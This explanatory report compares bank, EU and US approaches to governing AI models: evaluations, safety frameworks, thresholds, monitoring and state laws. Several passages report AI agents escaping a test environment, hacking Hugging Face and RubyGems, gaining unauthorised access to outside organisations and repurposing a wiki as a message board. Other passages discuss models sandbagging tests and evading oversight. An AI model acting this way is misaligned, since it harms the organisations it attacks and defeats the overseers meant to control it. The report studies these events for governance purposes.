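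The agencies also state that failing to follow the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism", but they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. A bank that skips validation therefore risks action mainly if an examiner can show that the omission made the bank unsafe, which may be easier after a loss.

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and AI agents because, according to OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The bank's general risk management should determine the controls on them. The guidance still covers other AI models, so it applies to a machine-learning model that predicts defaults but not to a language model that summarizes loan applications for the staff who approve them. It also excludes simple spreadsheets and fixed rules.

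Validators would find the language model harder to check in any case, because a summary contains no forecast to compare with later defaults, and the bank probably bought the model from a company that keeps its training data secret. The agencies planned to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI but had not done so by July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). The OCC's AI framework for its examiners is separate from SR 26-2.

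### Measured patients or a qualified challenger

The FDA's strongest evidence is a clinical trial, which the agency reviews before the device is sold. Bank regulators rely on a validator inside the bank to challenge the model, and an examiner may review the validator's work later. The validator can learn things that a trial can't reveal, such as why the developers dropped a variable or which data they discarded, and can object as soon as conditions change. A trial like IDx-DR's covers one version of the software, at a few sites, over a few months.

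The bank pays its validators' salaries, which weakens their ability to challenge its models. A validator who blocks a profitable model may annoy the people who decide on promotions, and an outsider reading the validation report can't easily tell whether the challenge was serious. The IDx-DR trial depended much less on anyone's willingness to resist pressure, because the company had no access to the results and the targets were already in writing.

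Relying on insiders makes more sense where the firm loses money from its model's errors. A bank loses money when its model approves someone who defaults, so it has a strong reason to find out why. If the model wrongly refuses a good borrower, the bank loses only a little profit and never learns of the mistake, while the borrower may lose a house. Similarly, when a medical device misses a disease, the patient bears most of the harm and the developer may never hear about it. People outside the firm therefore have a stronger reason than the firm to insist that wrongful refusals and missed diseases be measured.

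Hospitals could borrow a practice from banks and test the software they buy before using it on patients. A hospital that buys a 510(k) detector with no published results by age or sex could run it on 500 of its own past scans and compare the results with specialists' grades of the same scans. The specialists' time would cost money, and 500 scans would include few cases of a rare disease. But the hospital would find out whether the detector worked with its own cameras and patients, which the FDA's clearance may not have established.

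## General-purpose models in the EU: evaluations, risk estimates and a justified decision to release

A hospital can test an eye-disease detector because the detector has an agreed purpose. A frontier language model may draft a letter, repair a program and answer a question about viruses, so no single trial could show that it works safely. For such models, EU law requires the developer to look for ways the model could cause large-scale harm, test for them, and reduce the risks. Under a voluntary code, the developer also explains to the regulator why it considered the remaining risk acceptable.

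### What Articles 53 and 55 require

Article 53 of the AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, meaning models usable for many tasks. The developer must document the information listed in Annex XI, such as the model's architecture, how it was trained, and where the data came from. The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can request this documentation. Companies that build products on the model get a separate set of information. If the hiring tool ran on another company's language model, the tool's developer could ask about that model's limitations. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces a commitment to answer such requests within 14 days. Article 53 also requires a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

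Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning risks from the most advanced capabilities that could spread widely and harm public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing such as red-teaming. It must also assess and mitigate the systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model from theft and attack. Annex XI requires the developer's technical documentation to include the evaluation results and describe the adversarial testing.

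Article 55 doesn't specify which tests the developer must run or what result would be good enough. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, supplies much of the missing procedure. In its Safety and Security chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set out ten commitments for developers of models with systemic risk.

### From a scenario to a decision

A developer that signs the Code first writes a framework describing how it will assess risks and which ones it will accept. The developer must always consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; large cyberattacks; manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers; and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model. It must also look for other risks.

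For each risk, the developer writes scenarios. One scenario might be that ten small groups a year, none with laboratory training, try to make a dangerous pathogen with the model's help. Under the Code, the developer decides how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them.

The developer then gathers evidence from published research, past incidents and experts, and evaluates the model. Suppose it runs a human uplift study, in which 200 students with no laboratory experience attempt a harmless task that calls for similar skills. Ten of the 100 students working without the model finish the task, compared with 15 of the 100 who can use it.

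The next step is risk modelling, which traces the path from the model to the harm. Suppose making the pathogen takes four steps, each about as hard as the students' task, and success at one step doesn't affect the others. A group's chance of success is then 0.10⁴, or one in 10,000, without the model and 0.15⁴, or about one in 2,000, with it. For ten groups a year, the model adds

10 × (0.15⁴ − 0.10⁴) ≈ 0.004 attacks a year, or about one every 250 years.

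The estimate is sensitive to both the success rate and the number of groups that try. The exact 95% interval for the students' 15% success rate runs from 8.6% to 23.5%, and at 23.5% the model would add an attack about every 34 years. If 100 groups tried each year instead of ten, even the original success rate would mean an attack about every 25 years. Testing more students would narrow the interval, but no test of the model can measure how many groups will try.

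Measure 3.4 requires the developer to estimate the probability and severity of the harm, but the estimate may be "quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative". The developer could report one attack in 250 years or simply call the risk "moderate". A number is more useful to the AI Office, which can check the arithmetic and dispute the assumption of ten groups, whereas it's hard to show that "moderate" is wrong. The argument for allowing words is that a figure based on guesses can look far more reliable than it is. A range with its assumptions written out would avoid both problems, but the Code doesn't require one.

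The developer then compares the evidence with its own acceptance criteria. For each of the four risks, it must have defined measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. Suppose the next tier begins when 20% of novices can finish the laboratory task with the model's help. The measured 15% is below that, but the developer must also leave a safety margin in case the tests missed something, the model is improved after testing, or users get around its safeguards.

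The Code requires a margin "appropriate for the systemic risk" but doesn't give a size. If the result must be at least two percentage points below the higher tier's 20% threshold, the model stays in the lower tier. If the whole 95% interval must be below 20%, the model doesn't, because that is only possible if no more than 11 of the 100 students finished.

The developer may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold or restrict the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. A model that reaches a higher tier can still be released if safeguards make the risk acceptable. Measure 5.1 gives eight examples of safeguards, such as filtering the training data, giving only vetted users early access, and using techniques that provide "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees". A developer can satisfy the measure without using such techniques,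 and nobody has proved a guarantee of this kind for today's large models.

### Rigour, elicitation and outside evaluators

Appendix 3 of the Code sets the standard for the evaluations that support a release. They must have internal validity, so the result is accurate for the test setting, and external validity, so it is a usable guide to the model's behavior outside the test. Other researchers must also be able to reproduce them. The glossary suggests ways to show that an evaluation meets this standard, including large enough samples, measures of statistical power, and keeping test questions out of the training data, but there is no minimum sample size. If experts make 50 independent attempts to get dangerous help and none succeeds, the 95% upper limit on the success rate of such attempts is still 5.8%, and the developer has to argue that this is low enough.

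The appendix is more demanding about elicitation, which means getting a model to show everything it can do. A tester who writes poor prompts may conclude that a model can't plan a cyberattack when a patient criminal could get it to. The developer must at least match the skill of the attackers in its scenarios, and give the model the tools it is likely to have in use. If those attackers could retrain the model, the testers should try that too. They must also minimise the risk that the model deceives them, for example by recognising the test and deliberately doing badly. This last requirement is sensible, but it's difficult to know when a tester has met it.

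Evaluation teams need access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, since a refusal may hide a dangerous ability that an attacker could uncover. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

Independent outsiders must also evaluate the model, with two exceptions. The first covers a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. The new model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences, and the developer must know of no other reason to think it riskier. The second applies if the developer looked for outside evaluators early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

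A developer can release a model that outside evaluators considered too dangerous if the developer itself judges the risk acceptable. It must still give the AI Office any available reports from those evaluators and explain whether and how their findings affected its decision.

### What the Model Report has to justify

The developer reports all of this to the AI Office in a Safety and Security Model Report. Under Measure 7.2, it must justify in detail why it finds the risks acceptable, including its safety margins. It must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and explain how it made the decision to release, including any influence from outsiders.

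The conditions are probably the most useful of these. The developer of the language model might write that its case depends on novices being unable to get past the filter on biology questions. If someone then publishes a reliable way around the filter, the developer can't easily claim that nothing important has changed, and has to update the report. The indicators in the driverless shuttle's safety case work in a similar way.

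A good Model Report would come close to being a safety case. But the Code doesn't require the developer to break its main claim into smaller claims and attach evidence to each, so a critic may have to work out which test supports which conclusion.

The report must also include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, how the developer scored them, and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random selection stops the developer from picking flattering examples. But if one transcript in five showed a serious problem, five random samples would miss it about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), though the AI Office can ask for more samples.

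The developer doesn't need the AI Office's approval to release the model, but it must provide the report by the time it puts the model on the market. The developer can take another 15 business days if it supplies an interim report containing its justification and the AI Office thinks it is acting in good faith. It must then update the report before any deliberate change that would materially undermine the justification. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions. The public gets a summary at most, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

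### A voluntary code without a presumption of conformity

In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission describes the Code as an "adequate voluntary tool" for complying with the Act. Under Article 55, a developer may rely on the Code until a harmonised standard exists. A developer that doesn't follow the Code must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

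Article 55 grants a presumption of conformity to developers that follow harmonised standards, but not to those that follow the Code. Some academic papers state that the Code also creates this presumption, an understandable mistake because the article mentions codes and standards in consecutive sentences. The Code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". The AI Office can therefore tell a developer that has followed every measure that its evidence is still inadequate.

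Signing still has practical benefits. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) promised signatories "streamlined compliance". According to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025), the first 26 signatories included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, while Meta declined. Anthropic also signed, and xAI accepted only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta must still comply with Article 55 for any model with systemic risk that it offers in the EU.

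### The AI Office's first four months of enforcement

The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone under them until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Developers of models that were already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order corrective measures. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that fines also apply to false, incomplete or misleading answers to an information request. Developers therefore have a strong reason to be careful about what they tell the AI Office, even in a report that nobody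 checked before the model's release.

Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about Article 55. Cornelißen reports that the requests went to more than 30 developers, mostly companies that were not already in informal contact with the office.

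Two incidents in the summer drew more attention to OpenAI and Anthropic. An OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In October the Commission disclosed that it had sent both companies requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises the disputed question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing.

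The duty to report incidents has proved unclear too. OpenAI filed a report after its agents used a wiki in Graz as a message board. But a Commission spokesperson said in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that the company filed no formal report on its agents' attack on RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The Act doesn't make clear how serious an incident has to be to require a report. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

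Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents had occurred and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Checking developers' answers will require staff. The Commission's new enforcement team has 38 people (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*). The campaign group Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising these models by 2030 (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). In an open letter summarised by Uuk, Pour Demain and others argue that the most demanding duties rely on developers' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to verify claims such as evaluation results. Some independent testing has begun;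 in September, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

### Almost no benchmark questions on loss of control

Anyone can run public benchmarks, so a regulator could start with them when checking a developer's claims. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined in *Bench-2-CoP* whether such benchmarks cover the risks in the Code. They collected 194,955 questions from six general benchmarks and had a language model label each one with the capabilities and tendencies it tested. On a sample of 597 questions, the model's labels agreed well with human experts' labels.

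Only 844 questions (0.4%) concerned loss of control. Of these, 813 were classed as "misalignment", and most of those tested knowledge of ethical theories. A model can know these theories and still ignore its instructions. The other 31 questions covered autonomy, self-reasoning and power-seeking. No questions covered evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research.

Reported coverage of manipulation is much higher, at 88%, mostly because Prandi and colleagues counted questions on false statements and social bias. An ordinary factual question could therefore count as evidence about manipulation. Only 642 questions tested whether a model could manipulate, persuade or deceive.

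The percentages also depend on an odd choice of questions. More than half of the collection comes from MMLU, a set of exam questions. Most of the 115,700 MMLU items belong to its supplementary training set, and the actual MMLU test has about 14,000 questions. Removing the items outside the test would change the percentages, except those that are already zero.

The study shows that a developer can't meet the Code's requirements by submitting its scores on popular general benchmarks. It doesn't show that developers never test for loss of control, because it left out specialised tests of dangerous capabilities, including a biology test that two of the five developers it reviewed had used.

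### Average and worst-case scores

More specialised public tests exist. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) combined 19 of them into a Systemic Risk Index. They ran 1,188 test items on 18 models, covering the Code's four risks. They scored each model only on altered versions of the questions, because it may have seen the published ones in training. They changed the wording, tone or framing, or asked the model to reconsider its answer. They also placed each request in a simulated job, with background documents and some pressure to complete the task.

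Each model received two scores out of 100, where higher is safer. One is an average across all the altered versions, and the other is a worst-case score that counts only the model's worst result on each item. The worst-case scores were 14.8 to 36.6 points lower than the averages.

| Model | Average | Worst case | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.9 | 73.2 | 16.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.9 | 73.1 | 14.8 |
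| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4 | 35.8 | 36.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.4 | 50.3 | 22.1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 72.3 | 49.3 | 23.0 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 44.8 | 16.2 | 28.6 |

Scores inevitably drop somewhat when only the worst result counts. If a model responds safely to each of five versions of an item 90% of the time, and its failures are independent, it will respond safely to all five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Claude Haiku 4.5 also averaged about 90 but scored 73 in the worst case, so its failures were concentrated on particular items. Llama, Gemma and Qwen had nearly the same average, but Llama failed on at least one version of many more items.

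The average better predicts what happens when people phrase a request once and accept the answer. The worst case is more informative about deliberate misuse, but it still understates the risk because an attacker can try hundreds of versions instead of five.

How willing a model is to help with harm is also only part of the risk, since a weak model may not have much help to give. The index therefore lets users combine the safety score s with a capability score c:

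score = s¹⁻ʷ × (100 − c)ʷ, where w is the weight given to capability.

Suppose one model has a safety score of 90 and a capability score of 60, and a weaker model scores 50 and 20. If w is zero, the first looks much safer, at 90 against 50. If w is 0.5, they score 60 and 63, so the weaker model scores slightly higher. The Code does not determine the right weight.

Emmerson and colleagues say that the index doesn't measure legal compliance, and some of its evidence is thin. A human rater judged that 83% of a sample of altered requests still tested the original harm, but only two thirds of the requests about manipulation did. Language models graded many of the answers. Their grades generally agreed well with people's, but the human check included only five answers on loss of control.

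A developer could run the same comparison on more specialised tests of its own. The Code doesn't specify whether a Model Report should rely on the average or the worst case, so a developer with an average of 72 and a worst case of 36 would have to justify its choice. The AI Office can ask for enough of the individual answers to calculate the other figure.

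## Frontier companies' promises and the US laws that hold them to their word

The companies that build frontier models promised to police themselves before the EU had a Code for them to sign. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Samsung and China's Zhipu.ai, agreed to publish frameworks explaining how they would measure the risks of their models and when a severe risk would become "intolerable". According to the UK government, they also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep risks below their thresholds.

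Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* explains that a company's threshold is the level of risk that the company itself considers intolerable. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise while accepting very different risks. California now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and New York will do so from January 2027, but both states let developers decide most of what those frameworks contain.

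### Where companies draw the line

The thresholds in frontier frameworks, like the tiers in the EU Code, mostly concern what a model can do, and the company promises stronger safeguards once a model crosses one. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which has two levels, High and Critical.

| Danger | Anthropic's threshold | OpenAI's threshold |
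|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use them | High: gives novices meaningful help in creating them |
| New weapons of these kinds | Replaces scarce world-class experts for a well-funded team | Critical: enables an expert to develop one, or does all the laboratory work without people |
| Cyberattacks | None in this policy | High: automates attacks on reasonably protected targets. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems |
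| Automated AI research | Replaces all the company's researchers at competitive cost, or doubles the rate of AI progress | High: equals a mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. Critical: a superhuman researcher, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time |
| Sabotage by the model itself | People rely on it so heavily, with so much access, that serious sabotage is plausible | No threshold of its own, but extra safeguards at High or Critical |

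The companies' thresholds for known weapons are similar, but their thresholds for AI research differ. AI that doubles the speed of research could cross Anthropic's threshold, while OpenAI's measure of progress requires a fivefold speed-up sustained for several months.

In Anthropic's version, doubling the rate of progress means fitting two normal years of progress into one. If a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, "effective" computing power grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the rate, it would grow in a year by a factor of 9² = 81, not 18. In July 2026 the company added that the threshold is not met if the overall pace is steady or slowing, even if it would have been far slower without AI. So the threshold would not be met if AI kept the pace constant when it would otherwise have halved.

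Anthropic can also meet the threshold with a forecast, because a doubling counts if the company either observes or expects it. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A rule that required an observed doubling would have been easier to check but would have given less warning.

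Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company also sets alert thresholds on its tests to warn it before a model reaches one of these levels.

### Tests, reports and "strong arguments"

OpenAI first runs automated tests. For each test, it sets in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached a capability threshold. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the company treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Staff compile the scores in a Capabilities Report. If the scores leave doubt, the company can order slower studies, such as laboratory trials or attacks by human experts.

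The scores alone don't determine whether the model has crossed the threshold. A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group makes a "holistic judgment" about that. Suppose the warning score on a biology test was set in advance at 60% and a model scores 64%. The group may still decide, perhaps correctly, that the test was too easy and that the model is below the High level.

Anthropic has moved further from fixed tests. Its policy calls for a "strong argument", for example that small groups of users will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, and does not list evaluations. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report that covers its evidence on capabilities, its safeguards, the residual risk, and why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. Parts of these reports resemble a safety case. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides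 its argument about misalignment into numbered claims.

When it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that the model had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force. But it added that showing this was becoming difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

For a model above a threshold, the developer has to show that its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI does this in a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could happen and matches each with a safeguard, a method of measuring how well it works and the result it has to achieve. OpenAI also chooses that result. Suppose criminals send 10,000 requests a year for help with a weapon. A filter that stops 99% of them lets through 100, and one that stops 99.9% lets through ten. The framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and either filter might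 meet that standard. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it doesn't give a maximum probability.

### The people who decide

Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, the staff behind these assessments, in July 2026, but the company replied that the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Outsiders can't tell from the framework how many people are doing the testing.

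At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board. The board and the trust must approve the Risk Report only if the company's case relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already create much of the risk.

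Google DeepMind's 2025 framework calls for a safety case once a model reaches a critical capability level, and an internal governance body must find the safety case adequate before general release.

Outside reviewers have a larger role than they once did. Anthropic must obtain an outside review when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewers see an almost complete text and can publish their disagreements. They may not have a financial interest in the company, and the trust approves the choice of reviewer. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot, started in November 2026, in which four organizations, including the evaluators METR and Apollo Research, assess OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. A critical review would embarrass either company, which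 puts some pressure on it, but neither would have to stop a release.

### Four weeks in August

The model Astra has been the hardest test of OpenAI's framework so far. For Critical cyber capabilities, the framework's 2025 text makes an unusually firm promise to "halt further development" until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August 2026 that the company could not rule out such capabilities in Astra.

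Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described what OpenAI had done about this and about its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The company had paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks, strengthened the isolation of its research computers, and put its largest planned training run on hold. Automated monitors now checked Astra whenever it used tools, and staff had to pause any activity flagged as a serious breach unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI said monitoring took about a fifth as much computing power as running the monitored models. Some Astra training continued under the new controls.

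It is unclear whether this was the promised halt, because OpenAI had not yet concluded that Astra was at the Critical level. The promised halt also ends once the company has specified adequate safeguards, which the 2025 framework doesn't describe. OpenAI later concluded that Astra met the threshold. Its *Path to Astra* set out what the safeguards had to achieve against both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

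The threshold had an effect, since OpenAI accepted delays and large costs that its competitors could see. But the company wrote the standard for Critical safeguards while it had a Critical model waiting for release. In 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but 16 days before the release it still described the update as future work.

### How a promise changes

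A company can rewrite its framework at any time. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company publishes each new version with a log of changes, and it published five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Most of the changes were small, but two versions revised the threshold for AI research and one revised the threshold for new weapons.

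Under its original 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The most important rewrite, in February, separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to meeting the second list by itself. It still promises to delay when it has a clear lead, or when all its serious competitors can make strong arguments that their own models are safe.

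Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that pausing alone could make the world less safe, since the least careful developers would then set the pace. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one critic replied that moving from an unconditional promise to a conditional one is a "massive" change, and that the company could have written the condition into the policy at the start. These positions are compatible, because the new policy may be wiser even though people who relied on the old one were relying on a promise the company could withdraw.

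OpenAI had a clause about competitors a year earlier. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, provided that it says so publicly, doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stays more protective than the other developer. Suppose OpenAI's filter stops 99% of dangerous requests and a rival with an equally capable model stops 50%. Criminals would presumably use the rival's model, so OpenAI could argue that stopping only 90% adds little risk. If companies kept making this argument, safeguards across the industry would get weaker, even if the argument was sound each time.

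### A median score of 18%

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) compares the frameworks of 12 companies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It sets out 65 weighted criteria, such as whether a company states the maximum risk it will accept, and scores each company on every one, with quotations and reasons for all 780 scores.

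Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 companies on each criterion would have scored 54%, the study's "peer ceiling."

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment, such as safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

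The gap is widest for governance, where companies could copy established practice from other industries. Yet seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was also zero. Analysis has the lowest ceiling, which suggests that no company yet does it well. No company reached 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, because most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

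These scores measure what a company has written down, so they would underrate a careful company with a short framework and could overrate a careless one that promises things it never does. The scoring also involved judgement, and Campos, who co-wrote the study, had led the earlier paper that supplied the benchmark. Anthropic's 34% is for a policy it has since rewritten. Still, the quotations alone support the study's main complaint. Companies reserve the right to act "as appropriate" or say that they "may consider" a pause, so an outsider often can't tell whether they have kept their promises.

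### What California enforces

In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill intended to prevent catastrophic harm from frontier models. Its successor, SB 53, takes what a California Assembly committee analysis called a "very light-touch approach" based on transparency. The governor signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

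Such a developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including those from models it uses only internally. According to ZwillGen (2025), it must update the framework every year and send the state its assessments of catastrophic risk. It must also protect whistleblowers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes the act as a set of duties to disclose and report.

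The law also imposes three duties that hold the developer to what it publishes. The developer must follow its own framework. It must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or how it manages them, unless it makes them in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

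Suppose the developer of the frontier language model from the earlier examples promises in its framework that two outside teams will each attack the model for 20 days before release. If only one team does, the developer has broken the law, even if the model is safe. If the developer instead promises outside testing "where appropriate", it can skip the testing and argue that it wasn't appropriate. As Stelling and colleagues note, it is legally unclear what counts as violating a framework, and vague wording makes this worse.

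The rule on false statements has a similar limit. If the developer found 90 harmful answers to 1,000 test questions and reported nine, it would be liable. But if it found only nine because its questions were easy, the figure would be true. An attorney general could argue that the figure was misleading, but would have to show that the developer had no reasonable grounds for believing the questions were hard enough.

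A developer can also leave its firmest promises out of the document it writes to comply with the law. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, which covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control, and says its separate Responsible Scaling Policy "will remain our voluntary safety policy". Breaking a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy would not automatically violate the law, though a false public statement about that policy could.

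The law lets a developer change its framework, but the developer must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, argued that it stops companies from abandoning their commitments "quietly", which is accurate because they can still abandon them publicly.

### New York's deadlines and Illinois's auditors

New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027 and also covers developers with over $500 million in revenue. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), they will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The shorter deadline will give the state records of these incidents sooner, but developers still choose what goes into their frameworks.

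From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require large frontier developers to have an independent auditor judge their evidence every year. Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that no other state required such an audit when the law passed. How much the audit adds depends on whether the auditor checks that the developer follows its framework or that the framework is adequate.

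An auditor who checks adherence asks whether the company kept its written commitments. For the language model, the auditor would find the contracts with the two outside teams, count the days they worked, and confirm that the right executive read their reports before release. This is process evidence, and an auditor with no knowledge of biology could collect most of it. Checking adequacy is much harder because the auditor would have to judge whether two teams and 20 days were enough to find what a determined attacker would find, and whether the company's threshold for dangerous help is too high.

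It makes sense for laws of this type to focus on whether companies follow their own commitments. If the state doesn't say how much risk is acceptable, an auditor has no official standard for rejecting the level a company chooses. The outside review that Anthropic commissions each year under its own policy also covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A clean report from such an audit, like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, is only as informative as what the company wrote for itself.

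### Federal tests that nobody outside has seen

SB 53 allows for the possibility of federal safety standards, as Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* points out. So far, the federal government has only a voluntary testing arrangement. An executive order of June 2026 called for a framework that gives the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before release, but disclaimed any licensing requirement.

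Events that month made the arrangement look less voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to a licensing system in practice.

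This kind of access could produce better evidence than any published framework, because the government can run its own tests on the model, using classified knowledge of weapons that companies lack. But the White House had still not published its framework in early November, when The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it. The public therefore doesn't know the tests or any standard for passing them. A developer whose model the government holds back may not learn which result was the problem, and the public can't tell whether a model that goes on sale after 30 days passed, failed, or was never tested.

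### Flexible methods and checkable promises

The case for letting companies write their own rules is that testing methods go out of date faster than legislatures can act. Anthropic's first policy tied its tests to the computing power used in training and required a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in that power. The company dropped that figure in 2024 because nobody could predict capabilities well enough to justify it. By 2025, according to OpenAI, advances in reasoning were producing new capabilities with less training than before. If a 2023 statute had copied the sixfold margin, developers would have had to keep measuring training compute even as it mattered less each year.

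But the old policy's rigid numbers made it clear when the company had failed to meet them, which was an advantage. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It published these lapses, judged them to pose minimal risk, and extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. The longer interval may well have produced better tests. But if the policy had only required evaluations "at appropriate intervals", the three-day delay would not have counted as a lapse.

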